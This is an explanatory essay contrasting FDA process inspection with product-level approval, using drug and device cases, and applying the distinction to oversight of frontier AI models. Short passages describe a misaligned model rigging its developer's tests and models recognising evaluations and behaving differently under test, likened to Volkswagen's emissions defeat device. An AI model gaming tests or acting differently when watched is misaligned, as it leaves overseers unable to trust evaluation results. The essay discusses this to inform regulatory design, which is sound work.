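# When Process Assurance Suffices and When AI Systems Need Product-Level Approval

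## Checking how a product is made and checking the product itself

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Its inspectors can visit a maker to examine its equipment, its suppliers, and its records of what went wrong and who signed it off. Its reviewers can also examine evidence about the product itself, such as clinical trial results, before anyone may buy it. *Process assurance* is confidence based on evidence about how a maker designs, builds, tests and changes a product. *Product-level approval* is a regulator's permission to sell or use a particular product, given only after the regulator examines evidence about that product. The distinction now matters outside medicine because of proposals for an "FDA for AI", which are still in dispute in Washington in 2026.

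### One drug, an inspector and a reviewer

Apitegromab is a drug for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that causes progressive weakness. The most severe form affects infants and is typically fatal (Fidler, 2026, *Scholar Rock SMA drug approved by FDA*). Scholar Rock, the Massachusetts company that developed the drug, tested it in a trial at 48 hospitals. The trial, described in the systematic review *Role of Selected Myokines and Mineral Metabolism in Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, enrolled 188 patients aged 2 to 21 who could not walk and were already taking an existing treatment. Every four weeks, 128 received apitegromab and 60 received a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. After a year, the patients on the drug had gained 0.6 points on a standard scale of motor function, while those on placebo had lost 1.2.

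That 1.8-point difference pools two doses. Scholar Rock reports that at the lower dose, the one now on the label, the difference was 2.2 points and 34.2% of patients gained at least three points, compared with 13.5% on placebo. The p-values for these two figures are nominal, meaning they were not corrected for the number of comparisons in the trial. At the higher dose, the difference was 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. It is odd for a higher dose to have a smaller effect, and a reviewer has to decide how much that matters.

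In September 2025 the FDA refused the application. According to Scholar Rock's *FDA Issues Complete Response Letter (CRL) for Apitegromab* (2025), the refusal concerned only a contractor's plant in Bloomington, Indiana, which fills vials for many drug companies and which Novo Nordisk had bought in December 2024. The FDA raised no concern about the drug's safety or efficacy, and its findings at the plant were not specific to apitegromab. This is the company's account of a letter it received, but pharmaphorum's *Scholar Rock gets first drug approval as FDA okays Isembyld* (2026) also attributes the refusal to compliance problems at the plant, and the FDA's own correspondence with the plant is consistent with this explanation.

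FDA investigators had inspected the Bloomington plant from June 23 to July 14, 2025. The resulting warning letter, *Catalent Indiana, LLC MARCS-CMS 718189* (2025), describes more than 20 recorded incidents since August 2023 of mammalian hair in or around vial stoppers, in some cases touching the drug. Fierce Pharma's *Novo gets FDA warning letter at troubled Indiana site* reports that the hair came from cats and humans. Staff tried to remove the contaminated vials and released the rest. The company's investigators often concluded that the product was unaffected because the finished drug had passed tests for sterility and bacterial toxins. Customers kept finding hair. The FDA did not accept the passing tests as sufficient. Under US law, a drug is "adulterated" if its manufacturing methods and controls fall short of the required standard, even if the finished product passes its tests. After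 a call with the agency, the company contacted its customers about recalls. The FDA redacted the product names, so the letter does not show whether hair reached any vial of apitegromab.

Scholar Rock (2026) announced that August that it had eventually removed the plant from its application, and the FDA approved the drug on September 11, 2026, under the name Isembyld. A trial that compares motor scores cannot detect a hair in a stopper at a plant that will go on filling vials for years, and even perfect plant records would not show whether the drug has any effect on muscle.

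### The FDA's tools and the hazards behind them

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the legally required minimum of control over how firms make drugs, and the FDA enforces it by inspection. It is meant to prevent bad batches, such as those that are contaminated, mislabeled or the wrong strength. One reason for it is that testing a sample of the finished product can miss defects. The FDA notes that a manufacturer may test 100 tablets from a batch of two million, because testing destroys the tablets and patients need the rest. If one tablet in a thousand is defective, the chance that 100 tablets drawn at random all pass is 0.999 to the hundredth power, or about 90%, and about 2,000 defective tablets are then released. GMP therefore requires controls at each step, including *process validation*, which is evidence that a production process consistently yields output that meets its specification.

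Congress once dealt with bad batches by requiring checks on the product itself. From 1941 until 1997, it had the FDA certify batches of insulin for safety, potency and identity. By then, according to the FDA's own *Drug Therapeutics & Regulation in the U.S.*, manufacturers' practices had improved enough to make the programme unnecessary.

Manufacturing controls don't prevent harm from a drug that is dangerous even when made exactly to its formula. In 1937 an American company sold a syrup whose formula called for dissolving an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence that a new drug was safe before it went on sale, and in 1962 it also required evidence that the drug worked.

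Device makers must run a *quality management system*, the counterpart to drug GMP, with documented procedures for design, production, suppliers, complaints and the correction of faults. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* has governed these systems since February 2, 2026. It adopts ISO 13485, an international standard that regulators elsewhere also use. For most devices, the rules apply at an earlier stage than the drug rules do. They require *design controls*, the steps for setting, reviewing, verifying and validating a design before production starts, since a correctly assembled pump can still be badly designed.

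How closely the FDA examines a device itself depends on the device's risk. The FDA sorts devices into three classes, with Class III the riskiest, and each class has a usual route to market.

| Route to market | Typical device | What the maker must show | Hazard the route was built for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review before sale (most of Class I) | Elastic bandage, tongue depressor | Compliance with general rules on registration, labelling and manufacture | Shoddy or mislabelled goods |
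| 510(k) clearance (most of Class II) | Infusion pump, powered wheelchair | Substantial equivalence to a device already legally on sale | A new version less safe than the one it resembles |
| De Novo classification (Class I or II) | The first smartwatch app to record a heart trace | That general rules, with special controls if necessary, reasonably assure safety and effectiveness | A new kind of device, at low or moderate risk, with no predecessor for comparison |
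| Premarket approval, or PMA (Class III) | Pacemaker, replacement heart valve | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical data, that this device is safe and effective | A device whose failure can kill or maim |

De Novo exists because a device with no equivalent on the market would otherwise go into Class III automatically, even if its risks are low. Once the FDA has classified a device through De Novo, later manufacturers can use it as the comparison for their own 510(k).

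For the riskiest products, the law requires both product review and process checks, and treats them as answering separate questions. A pacemaker needs a PMA and also a factory that passes inspection. In February 2026, the FDA retired its dedicated programme for inspecting makers of PMA devices before and after approval, and it now uses a single inspection programme for device manufacturers, according to its *Quality Management System Regulation* questions page. Apitegromab shows that drugs also need to pass both kinds of check.

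### Testing joined to a veto

People who propose an "FDA for AI" usually have the premarket review of drugs in mind. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this kind of review *approval regulation* and defines it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step, in whole or in part. Many rules include mandatory testing or a regulator's veto, but not both. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, required AI developers to report certain test results to the government but gave no official the power to stop a release. An official can refuse an ordinary business licence, but applicants don't have to run an experiment to get one.

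Combining the two kinds of check changes how firms behave. A drug company follows the FDA's rules on trial design because it needs the results to win approval, and it tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator's standard is probably higher than its own. Most of its profit also comes from its newest products, so even a rich firm wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will review the next one. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly observes that companies' incentives to comply are strongest before a product reaches the market, and that the FDA's ability to act drops once it is on sale.

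Premarket approval of a pacemaker easily fits the definition, but GMP inspection does not, and Carpenter and Ezell list it among the FDA's other activities. The 510(k) route falls between the two because the FDA can refuse clearance but often decides by comparing the device with an older one, without any new clinical trial.

Product review has its own weakness because the maker usually produces the evidence. In April 1960 the FDA approved MER/29, the first drug designed to block the body's production of cholesterol. Reports of cataracts, hair loss and skin damage followed, and the manufacturer, Merrell, withdrew the drug two years later. The FDA recounts that a company whistleblower then gave it evidence that the application contained falsified laboratory results. A grand jury indicted the firm and three of its scientists. The reviewers had rightly looked at evidence of the drug's effects,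 but that evidence was false. The power to reject a product is about as useful as the testing process that informs it, so even a regulator who cares only about the product has reason to inspect the laboratory.

### What the regulator examines, and what sets the rules off

Arguments about AI oversight often confuse two choices. One is what evidence a regulator examines, which can concern the process or the product. The other is what triggers the rules. They can apply because a firm operates, because it has made a certain product, or because someone wants to use the product for a certain purpose.

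All three triggers apply in medicine. Running a drug plant is enough to bring in inspectors, and the Bloomington visit was a routine inspection of the whole site. Marketing a drug requires approval, which regulates what Carpenter and Ezell call "the molecule even more than the firm". Approval is also for a particular use. Isembyld's covers people aged two and over who already take a particular type of treatment for the disease. The evidence that decides a case can concern something other than what triggered the review. For example, Scholar Rock's application for one molecule failed because of evidence about a building.

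AI laws can mix these choices in the same way. A law could cover every developer above a certain size and still require tests of each model. Another could apply model by model and require only records of how the developer trained each one. Someone who says AI rules should "regulate the company instead of the model" may be referring to whom the law covers or to what it checks, and the two have very different consequences.

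Two studies of the FDA's lessons for AI disagree about what should trigger approval. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, holds that FDA-style checks carry over best to specific applications, such as a hiring tool or a diagnostic aid, where an examiner can ask whether the product works for its purpose. It sees a possibly intractable problem in checking the general model underneath, because nobody can list the possible harms in advance. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the London-based Ada Lovelace Institute, makes nearly the opposite recommendation. It calls for an approval gate at the model itself, as the most obvious point at which risks can spread, and a second gate for high-risk applications.

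AI Now's objection is strong where the harm is diffuse or unforeseen. It is weaker where an examiner can name the harm beforehand, such as help with building a biological weapon. The application is a poor place to look for that kind of harm, because a person who misuses a general chatbot doesn't need a licensed product built on top of it.

### When the product is a model

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Developers make one in stages. In pretraining, software runs an enormous quantity of text, code and images through a neural network and adjusts the network's numerical weights, often hundreds of billions of them, until it predicts well what comes next. The developer then adjusts the weights further in post-training. Some of this uses examples of good answers. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks,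 a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, test the model for usefulness and hazards during and after these stages, and employees often work with it before the public can. To release the model, the developer can keep the weights and offer it as an online service, which lets the developer filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. It can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them. Developers continue to change models after release by retraining them, rewriting their standing instructions and connecting them to new tools.

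Two hazards of such models matter most here. A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could enable severe harm, such as skilled cyberattack or help with biological weapons. *Misalignment* is a model's tendency to pursue ends its developers or users did not intend. A model can have one without the other. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen but reliably refuses to do so has the capability and may still be well aligned. A weak model that rigs its developer's tests is misaligned, though it may be unable to do much damage. Both properties emerge from training without anyone writing them into the software, and a developer can follow its own procedures exactly and still not know that they are there.

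That makes the choice harder than it was for the plant with hair in its stoppers. Someone drafting a statute, running an agency or setting terms for a large purchase has to decide, for each hazard, whether evidence about the developer's process is enough or whether someone with the power to reject the model must examine it before people use it. Some hazards will call for both, which can delay useful products. People with spinal muscular atrophy waited almost a year longer for apitegromab because of faults at a plant that were not specific to the drug. The decision-maker also has to choose what triggers each kind of check, because a model that doesn't meet the trigger won't be checked.

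## Finding where a hazard enters and whether a test can detect it

Four questions go most of the way towards deciding which kind of check a hazard needs.

1. Does the hazard enter through the design, through production, or through a later change?
2. Has anyone demonstrated a link from the settings of the process to the property that makes the product safe?
3. Can a test of the finished product find the hazard at the rate that matters?
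4. Can anyone stop the harm after release?

A design hazard is present in every correctly made copy, so an inspector who checks only that the factory follows the design will miss it. If a maker has shown how its manufacturing settings affect the product's safety, its records of those settings can replace product tests. Otherwise, the records show only that the maker was careful. If no test can detect the hazard, a reviewer has no test result to justify refusing the product. A regulator can accept more doubt about a product's safety before it goes on sale if the maker could quickly recall it should it prove dangerous.

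### A bad recipe and a bad batch

Elixir Sulfanilamide was the syrup that led Congress to demand safety evidence in 1938. Its active ingredient, sulfanilamide, worked well against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely for some time as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form in the southern states (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. His recipe was 10% drug, 72% diethylene glycol and 16% water (Akst, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, 2013). The firm's control laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, found all three satisfactory, and tested nothing else. The firm then sent out 633 shipments.

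When chemists analysed the medicine that patients in Tulsa, Oklahoma, had taken, they found the ingredients the company had declared. The firm's owner said that "there was no error in the manufacture of the product", and he was right, so inspecting the mixing and bottling could not have revealed the danger. Ballentine notes that a few simple tests on animals would have exposed it. A search of the medical journals would have too, because they had already reported that one ingredient, diethylene glycol, could damage the kidneys, but the law in 1937 did not require animal tests or a literature search.

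A process rule, like today's design controls for medical devices, could have forced the same discovery by requiring the firm to test new formulas for toxicity. But the firm would have judged its own results, whereas the 1938 law required firms to submit the evidence on a new drug to someone with no stake in selling it.

Three years later, in December 1940, the Winthrop Chemical Company of New York shipped about 400,000 tablets labelled as sulfathiazole, an effective drug related to sulfanilamide. Time magazine described sulfathiazole as the best treatment for staphylococcal infections of the bloodstream. The tablets contained phenobarbital, a powerful sedative. US Deadly Events' *1941 — Sulfathiazole Winthrop Poisoning (tablets contaminated with phenobarbital)*, a compilation of press reports and later books, includes one account that attributes the contamination to a mistake during tableting.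 According to another, the average tablet in one lot contained 350 mg of phenobarbital and no sulfathiazole. A dose of 100 to 150 mg is enough to put a person to sleep. If that account is right, patients with pneumonia took a large dose of sedative and nothing for the infection. Death counts range from 17 possible cases in April 1941 to at least 82 in a later book. The FDA chronology *Time Line* gives nearly 300 deaths and injuries combined.

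A clinical trial of sulfathiazole would have missed this, because nothing was wrong with the formula. Better controls in the plant could have prevented it. FDA investigators found many control failures there, and *The 1941 Sulfathiazole Disaster and the Birth of Good Manufacturing Practices* (Swann, 1999) traces modern GMP to the detailed production rules the agency then imposed on Winthrop and the rest of the industry. Winthrop pleaded guilty to adulteration and misbranding, and the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of sulfathiazole* records a fine of $15,800.

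A simple product test would also have worked. If the average tablet held no sulfathiazole, almost any tablet from the lot would have failed an identity test. US rules now require makers to confirm the identity and strength of each active ingredient in every batch before releasing it. So a product test can sometimes catch a hazard that enters in production, depending largely on how many units are bad.

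### Design faults in recalled devices

The FDA's first good manufacturing practice rules for medical devices, issued in 1978, covered manufacture, packing, storage and installation, but not design. According to the preamble to FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996), about 44% of the quality problems that led to voluntary recalls (corrections or removals of devices already sold) from October 1983 to September 1989 were design errors. The devices ranged from patient chair lifts to pacemakers and ventilators.

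The share was far higher for software. A study of software-related recalls from fiscal years 1983 to 1991 attributed more than 90% of software-related device failures to design errors, generally because the maker had not validated the software before routine production. FDA elsewhere reports that 45 to 50% of all device recalls from 1985 to 1989 stemmed from poor design, including software.

These figures don't show how often devices fail or how many people the failures hurt, and they depend on someone having assigned the right cause to each recall. Even so, inspecting only production would have missed the source of nearly half the problems. Congress responded by adding process assurance at an earlier stage. In 1990 it let the FDA regulate design, and the 1996 rule added design controls. The FDA thought adequate design controls might have prevented the faults, which is a reasonable judgement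 but not a measured effect.

Software scores so high on design because copying a program introduces almost no variation. If one copy has a bug, they all do. Copies of a frontier model's weights are also identical, but its training fits the scheme less well. Abilities and tendencies emerge during the training run, so a hazard can enter in what looks like production, even when everything goes to plan.

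More recent FDA work suggests that the balance between design and production causes varies with severity. *Class II Recall Analysis* (Andress, 2021) reports that device design was the most common root cause among 118 Class I recalls from 2016 to 2018. A Class I recall involves a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Among 437 Class II recalls in the year to September 2020, where the likely harm was temporary or the chance of serious harm remote, the most common root cause was process control. Andress also lists changes to software and to production processes as causes. Evidence about the maker or the product from before such a change may no longer hold.

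### From process settings to a safe product

Heat sterilisation is an example of a demonstrated link. Microbiologists can measure how fast steam at a given temperature kills resistant spores. Suppose a vial starts with a million spores and each minute of steam kills nine-tenths of those still alive. After twelve minutes, the expected number of survivors is one-millionth of a spore, so the chance that the vial still contains a live one is about one in a million. No affordable test of finished vials could confirm so low a figure, but a temperature record can support it if the steam reaches every vial and the spores in the measurements were at least as heat-resistant as those in the product.

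Some drug makers already rely on links of this kind. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes process analytical technology, in which a maker uses process controls and measurements taken during production, instead of single laboratory results, to decide whether to release a batch.

Often the link rests on weaker evidence. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.*, a dispute between the FDA and a generic drug maker, Judge Wolin (1993) described how firms validate a process. For a new product, the firm makes at least three consecutive batches under close control and tests each one intensively. Three passes alone are very weak evidence, because a process that ruined 63% of its batches would still produce three good ones in a row about 5% of the time. The stronger evidence comes from detailed measurements within each batch,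 such as tests of samples from the parts of a powder blend where the drug is most likely to be too weak or too strong.

For an established product, a firm can review its past batches. Wolin thought the firm should generally aim to include 20 to 30 batches, and that a process with a failure rate of 10% or more needed revision. Those numbers are roughly consistent, since a firm needs 29 straight passes to rule out a 10% failure rate with 95% confidence. But the review has to count the failures. Barr had been leaving out failing results whenever a retest passed, and had not explained gaps in its series of batches.

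Barr also argued that the FDA had approved its procedures when it approved the drugs. Wolin rejected that defence, noting that a firm often wins approval based on a smaller batch and that moving to full production may reveal new problems. Product-level approval had not shown that the process would keep working at scale.

### How many units a sample must contain

If a share *p* of the units in a large batch is bad and a tester draws *n* units at random, the chance that the sample contains no bad unit is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% of units contaminated and a sample of 20, that chance is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the tester will usually find no contamination.

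| Share of units that are bad | Chance that a sample of 20 misses them all | Units needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.998% | about 3 million |

The amount of testing needed depends mainly on the rate of bad units that the regulator wants to rule out, and each tenfold cut in that rate requires about ten times as much testing. The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

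The drug company Morton-Norwich once tried to use this limitation as a legal defence. It sold gauze pads soaked in an antibacterial drug and labelled them sterile. Samples had passed the standard test before shipment, but FDA analysts later found mould in other pads from the same lot. The company argued that sterility is a matter of probability, so a product that has passed a properly conducted sample test counts as sterile even if some untested units are contaminated. Judge Munson (1978) rejected this argument in *United States v. Morton-Norwich Products, Inc*. He reasoned that a doctor or nurse who reads "sterile" on a packet takes it to mean that the pad inside has no contamination at all, and he held the company to that meaning while admitting that it was difficult, if not impossible, to meet.

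Inspections of the plant were also inconclusive. An FDA inspector reported no major violations in February 1973 but substantial ones in June. Munson found too little evidence that the company had broken GMP rules when it made the pads, but convicted it because the pads themselves were contaminated.

### Testing until a batch passes

A maker that is allowed to keep retesting can eventually get almost any batch to pass. A batch with a 30% chance of passing any single test has about an 83% chance of passing at least once in five tries (1 − 0.7⁵). If the maker keeps the pass and discards the failures, it can show a clean record. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance".

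Barr's dispute with the FDA centred on retesting. FDA inspectors had criticised the company in 1989, 1991 and 1992, and in 1992 each side sued the other. When a chemical test gave a result outside the permitted range and the laboratory could find no error, Barr had two other analysts retest the same sample. If both retests passed and the average of all three results fell within the range, Barr released the batch.

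Suppose the rules allow between 90 and 110% of the labelled strength and the three results are 89, 91 and 91. The average is just over 90, so the batch passes. But the readings are so close that the instrument may not be able to distinguish them, and the true strength could easily be 89. Wolin held that Barr could not rely on the rule. The FDA's 2022 guidance gives a contrasting example, in which a first result of 89.5 is followed by seven retests between 98.8 and 99.1, and a full investigation finds nothing wrong in production. The maker might then reasonably conclude that the first result was a fluke.

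Barr's formula was much stricter than unlimited retesting. If the tests were independent, the batch with a 30% chance of passing each test would have been released at most 36% of the time, compared with 83% if one pass in five tests were enough. But the formula allowed Barr to set aside a failing result without establishing why the test had failed. If the average still failed, Barr drew a fresh sample from the batch. Wolin ordered the recall of eight batches that the company had released based on fresh samples.

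In one batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets tested contained 64.8% of the labelled codeine, below the outer limit of 75%. Barr tested another 50, all of which passed, and released the batch. If one tablet in 60 were that weak, another 50 would all pass about 43% of the time, so those passes proved little. The test was meant to find uneven tablets, and it had already found one. Wolin ordered that batch recalled as well.

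The government argued that a single failing result was enough to reject a batch unless the maker could invalidate that result, even if only one tablet in a million failed. Wolin rejected this position as extreme, but he ordered recalls of 12 of the 15 batches in dispute. He also stopped distribution of 24 products until Barr had validated how it made them, and told firms to decide in advance when retesting must end. The FDA now advises makers to set the maximum number of retests in a written procedure and to report every result, passing or failing.

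The trade journal BioPharm International says the judge's "peculiar" conclusions and the FDA's response to them turned a minor problem into a major one. Yet it considers retesting until a result passes to be the most significant abuse of statistics in the field. An AI developer could commit the same abuse if it can rerun a safety test on a model and choose which run to submit.

### Failures too rare to count

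If a product passes 1,000 independent trials, its failure rate could still be 0.3%, because a product with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. Statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound, which is roughly three divided by the number of trials. At a 0.3% failure rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures, which might be tolerable for a fault that wastes an afternoon but not for one that can kill. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses takes about three million trials without a failure.

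For software that flies aircraft or controls reactors, measuring the failure rate by testing would take impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Dividing that by the number of copies on test gives the expected wait for the first failure, which is more than 1.1 million years for one copy and 114 years for 10,000 copies. Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

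Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examine two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one program in their data, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers can make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs each, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing also can't establish independence where reliability is very high. If two versions each fail once in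 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, they will fail together around once in ten billion hours. Even if the real rate is a thousand times higher, a century of testing will probably not produce a joint failure. Multiplying the failure rates of several AI safeguards also assumes that their failures are independent.

Butler and Finelli find one exception. A system that acts rarely in use but runs quickly in a test can build up experience much faster in testing. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles one input a month needs only about 16 days of testing to meet the same target, while one that handles ten inputs a second needs more than a million years. For other systems, they conclude, engineers must either accept a reliability target that tests can confirm or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and "neither option is very appealing". A regulator can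 still approve or reject the product, but has to rely mostly on evidence about how the maker designed and checked it.

### A test built for another hazard

Larger samples do not help if the test responds to the wrong thing. In late 2007 and early 2008, patients in the United States suffered severe allergic reactions and sudden drops in blood pressure after receiving heparin, a blood thinner extracted from pig intestines. The FDA received reports of dozens of deaths, though many of the patients were already very ill and it could not tie every death to the drug. The heparin had passed the standard tests, which relied heavily on how strongly it slowed clotting. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had apparently added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheaper substance that also slows clotting. Chemists identified it only when they used methods that distinguish molecules by their structure,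 and regulators then added such methods to the standard tests.

Running more of the old tests would have been useless, as the sampling formula shows. If a test detects only a share *s* of the bad units sampled, the chance of missing the problem becomes (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. With a test that detects one bad unit in ten, a 1% contamination rate is as hard to find as a 0.1% rate would be with a perfect test, so the tester needs 2,995 units instead of 299. If the test can't detect the contaminant at all, *s* is zero, and the chance of missing it is 100% whatever the sample size.

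Process checks had gaps too. The FDA did not inspect the Chinese plant that supplied the active ingredient before allowing its use, because it had confused the plant with another of a similar name. An inspection might still have missed the fraud. The adulteration probably happened earlier, among the suppliers of crude heparin, and an inspector would have had to trace the raw material back to them.

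The arithmetic in this section also assumes that trials are independent. A thousand trials covering ten situations, with a hundred near-identical variations of each, may provide little more information than ten trials would, and ten clean trials leave an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate. The test conditions must also represent real use. One witness in the Barr case gave the example of staff who sample the first 50 tablets off a machine when they should take some from the beginning, middle and end of the run. Software's chance of failure depends on its inputs. Someone trying to misuse a product does not choose inputs at random, so a low failure rate among ordinary users is little guide to what that person can achieve.

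Finally, the arithmetic assumes that the product does not react to the test, which is true of a tablet but not of every product. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. AI models can also recognise or suspect that they are being tested (evaluation awareness), and then even a million clean trials may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use.

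### Getting the product back

The certainty a regulator needs before release depends partly on what anyone can do afterwards. The recall of Elixir Sulfanilamide was about as thorough as a recall can be. The FDA assigned practically its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists, who went through thousands of order slips and tracked down Massengill's 200 salesmen. They and their helpers recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons made. Patients had drunk the rest, just under six gallons, and more than 100 of them died.

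The company's first telegrams asked for the syrup back without mentioning that it could kill. The FDA made the company send stronger ones, but it could legally seize the syrup only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Ballentine notes that if the label had read "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to ensure the syrup's recovery.

Winthrop's recall went worse. Within days of the tablets shipping in December 1940, a doctor complained about a dangerously drowsy patient, and the company's own chemists found the phenobarbital. Yet at the end of March, the head of the FDA was still complaining publicly that the firm had not satisfactorily explained why it had not notified the agency at once. By April 2, searchers had recovered about 280,000 of some 386,000 tablets.

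Both medicines caused sudden, unusual symptoms that doctors could trace to a labelled container. A recall is much less likely to work when the harm takes years to appear or looks like ordinary illness. The developer of an online AI model can cut off access far faster than anyone can collect bottles, but it can't take back instructions that a user has already copied.

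## Inspecting the maker's process

An FDA investigator who visits a maker of infusion pumps starts with the company's risk management file, which lists the ways a pump could hurt a patient and what the company does to prevent each one. FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the agency's manual for these visits, tells investigators to choose which records to examine based on those risks. Before arriving, they also read injury reports, past recalls and complaints. FDA Law Blog's *Another QMSR Town Hall* (2026) reports that officials at a public meeting said they would also ask for documents showing how the company carries out each risk control.

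The manual took effect in February 2026 together with the Quality Management System Regulation, which adopts the ISO 13485 standard. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) describes that standard as "substantially similar" to the 1996 rule the regulation replaced. The main gain is that companies selling abroad no longer have to satisfy two sets of requirements, which the FDA expects to save about $532 million a year after costs.

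Inspections changed more. The old method covered four parts of a company's system: management, corrective action, design and production. *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (Mullen and Baumhardt, 2026) lists six areas under the new method, with changes and suppliers now treated as separate areas. On most visits, the investigator must examine at least one element in each area. For a company the FDA has never inspected, or one awaiting premarket approval, the investigator follows a longer, fixed list of elements. In either case, the investigator examines only a sample of the system, and the FDA states on the form listing its findings that the list is not exhaustive.

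Investigators can also read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which were off limits under the old rule. These may be the best evidence of what a company knew about its own faults. But Mullen and Baumhardt wonder whether companies will put less detail in their audits now that the FDA can read them. An FDA official quoted in RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* said investigators need a reason to ask for these files, such as a violation in risk management. That may preserve some candour, but it also keeps investigators from seeing the most revealing documents until something else looks wrong.

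The FDA cannot inspect every device maker often. Its *2024 CDRH Safety Report* counts nearly 22,000 device firms worldwide. The agency gives makers of the lowest-risk devices the lowest inspection priority, and it accepts audits by approved private organisations in place of its own routine inspections. About 6,950 manufacturers take part in that audit programme.

### From a complaint to a corrective action

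Suppose a nurse complains that a pump stopped during an infusion without sounding its alarm. The investigator asks for the complaint file and checks whether the company recorded which pump it was, found out why it stopped, and decided correctly whether to report the event. Makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions likely to cause them if they happened again.

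If the company blamed a cracked battery connector, the investigator can look for other complaints about connectors and review the checks staff made when the parts arrived and any batches they rejected. The corrective action record should show what the company changed, whether anyone tested the new connector before production switched to it, and whether the complaints stopped. The risk file should reflect what the company learned. The company must also decide what to do about pumps already in hospitals, and keep a record of any repair or removal even if it decides it does not have to notify the FDA.

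A break anywhere in this trail can be a violation, whether or not a device has failed. The online appendix to Ball, Siemsen and Shah's *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), a study of FDA device inspections, reprints some findings with the companies' names removed. One company had changed how it dealt with suppliers that refused to be audited without opening the corrective action record its own procedure required. Another tracked its problems with a statistical tool inadequate for spotting trends.

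Drug makers keep similar records, but the rules on which ones they can withhold are different. Under FDA's *Questions and Answers Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements Records and Reports*, if a routine internal audit finds a fault in a mixing step and the company changes the mixing time, investigators can see the revised procedures and any investigation of affected batches. Reports that a company writes in response to a complaint or a failed batch don't count as internal audits, so it can't withhold them on that ground.

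### Whether a process is validated

A maker must validate any process whose results it cannot fully check afterwards. Heat-sealing a sterile pouch is one such process, because measuring a seal's strength means pulling it apart, which ruins the pouch. The maker therefore finds the ranges of temperature, pressure and time that produce sound seals, and keeps production within them.

Investigators read the plan and the results rather than repeating the experiments. They check whether the company set its pass mark before it ran the tests, whether it tested enough pouches to support its claim, at the edges of the range as well as the middle, and whether it showed that the strength test itself was reliable. One finding in the appendix concerns a company that had not adequately validated a test it used to accept assembled parts. Investigators then compare the validated range with production records.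 If the sealing machine has been running five degrees above that range, the validation no longer covers what it makes. A new machine or pouch material may also require the company to validate again.

When the FDA announces an inspection for a device awaiting premarket approval, it asks whether validation is complete and delays the visit if it is not.

Validation shows that a process meets its specification, but not whether the specification is safe. Under the manual, investigators may cite a company for ignoring its design procedures, but they may not list doubts about whether a particular design is safe or effective. Instead, they collect the evidence and pass it to the product reviewers. They also don't routinely take physical samples. When they take samples for a sterility test, the laboratory normally needs 60 units, and testing that many would still miss contamination in one unit per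 hundred more than half the time.

### What findings lead to

At the end of the visit, the investigator gives the company a written list of any significant violations. The company should reply within 15 business days with its corrections or a plan for them. The FDA then classifies the inspection.

| Classification | What the investigator found | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | Nothing objectionable, or nothing serious enough to pursue | No regulatory action |
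| Voluntary action indicated | Faults unlikely to produce defective devices | The company makes corrections, which the FDA checks at the next inspection |
| Official action indicated | Serious, systemic or repeated faults that may put patients at significant risk | A warning letter, court action or another regulatory step |

The FDA's main tool is a warning letter, followed by another inspection. Some companies fix their faults only long enough to pass that inspection. The manual suggests requiring such a company to submit a yearly audit by an outside expert for up to two years, with a statement from its chief executive that it has made the corrections. If the faults persist, the FDA can ask a court to seize the devices or stop production. Serious faults in a company's quality system can also delay premarket approval of a device.

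### Adulterated without a defect

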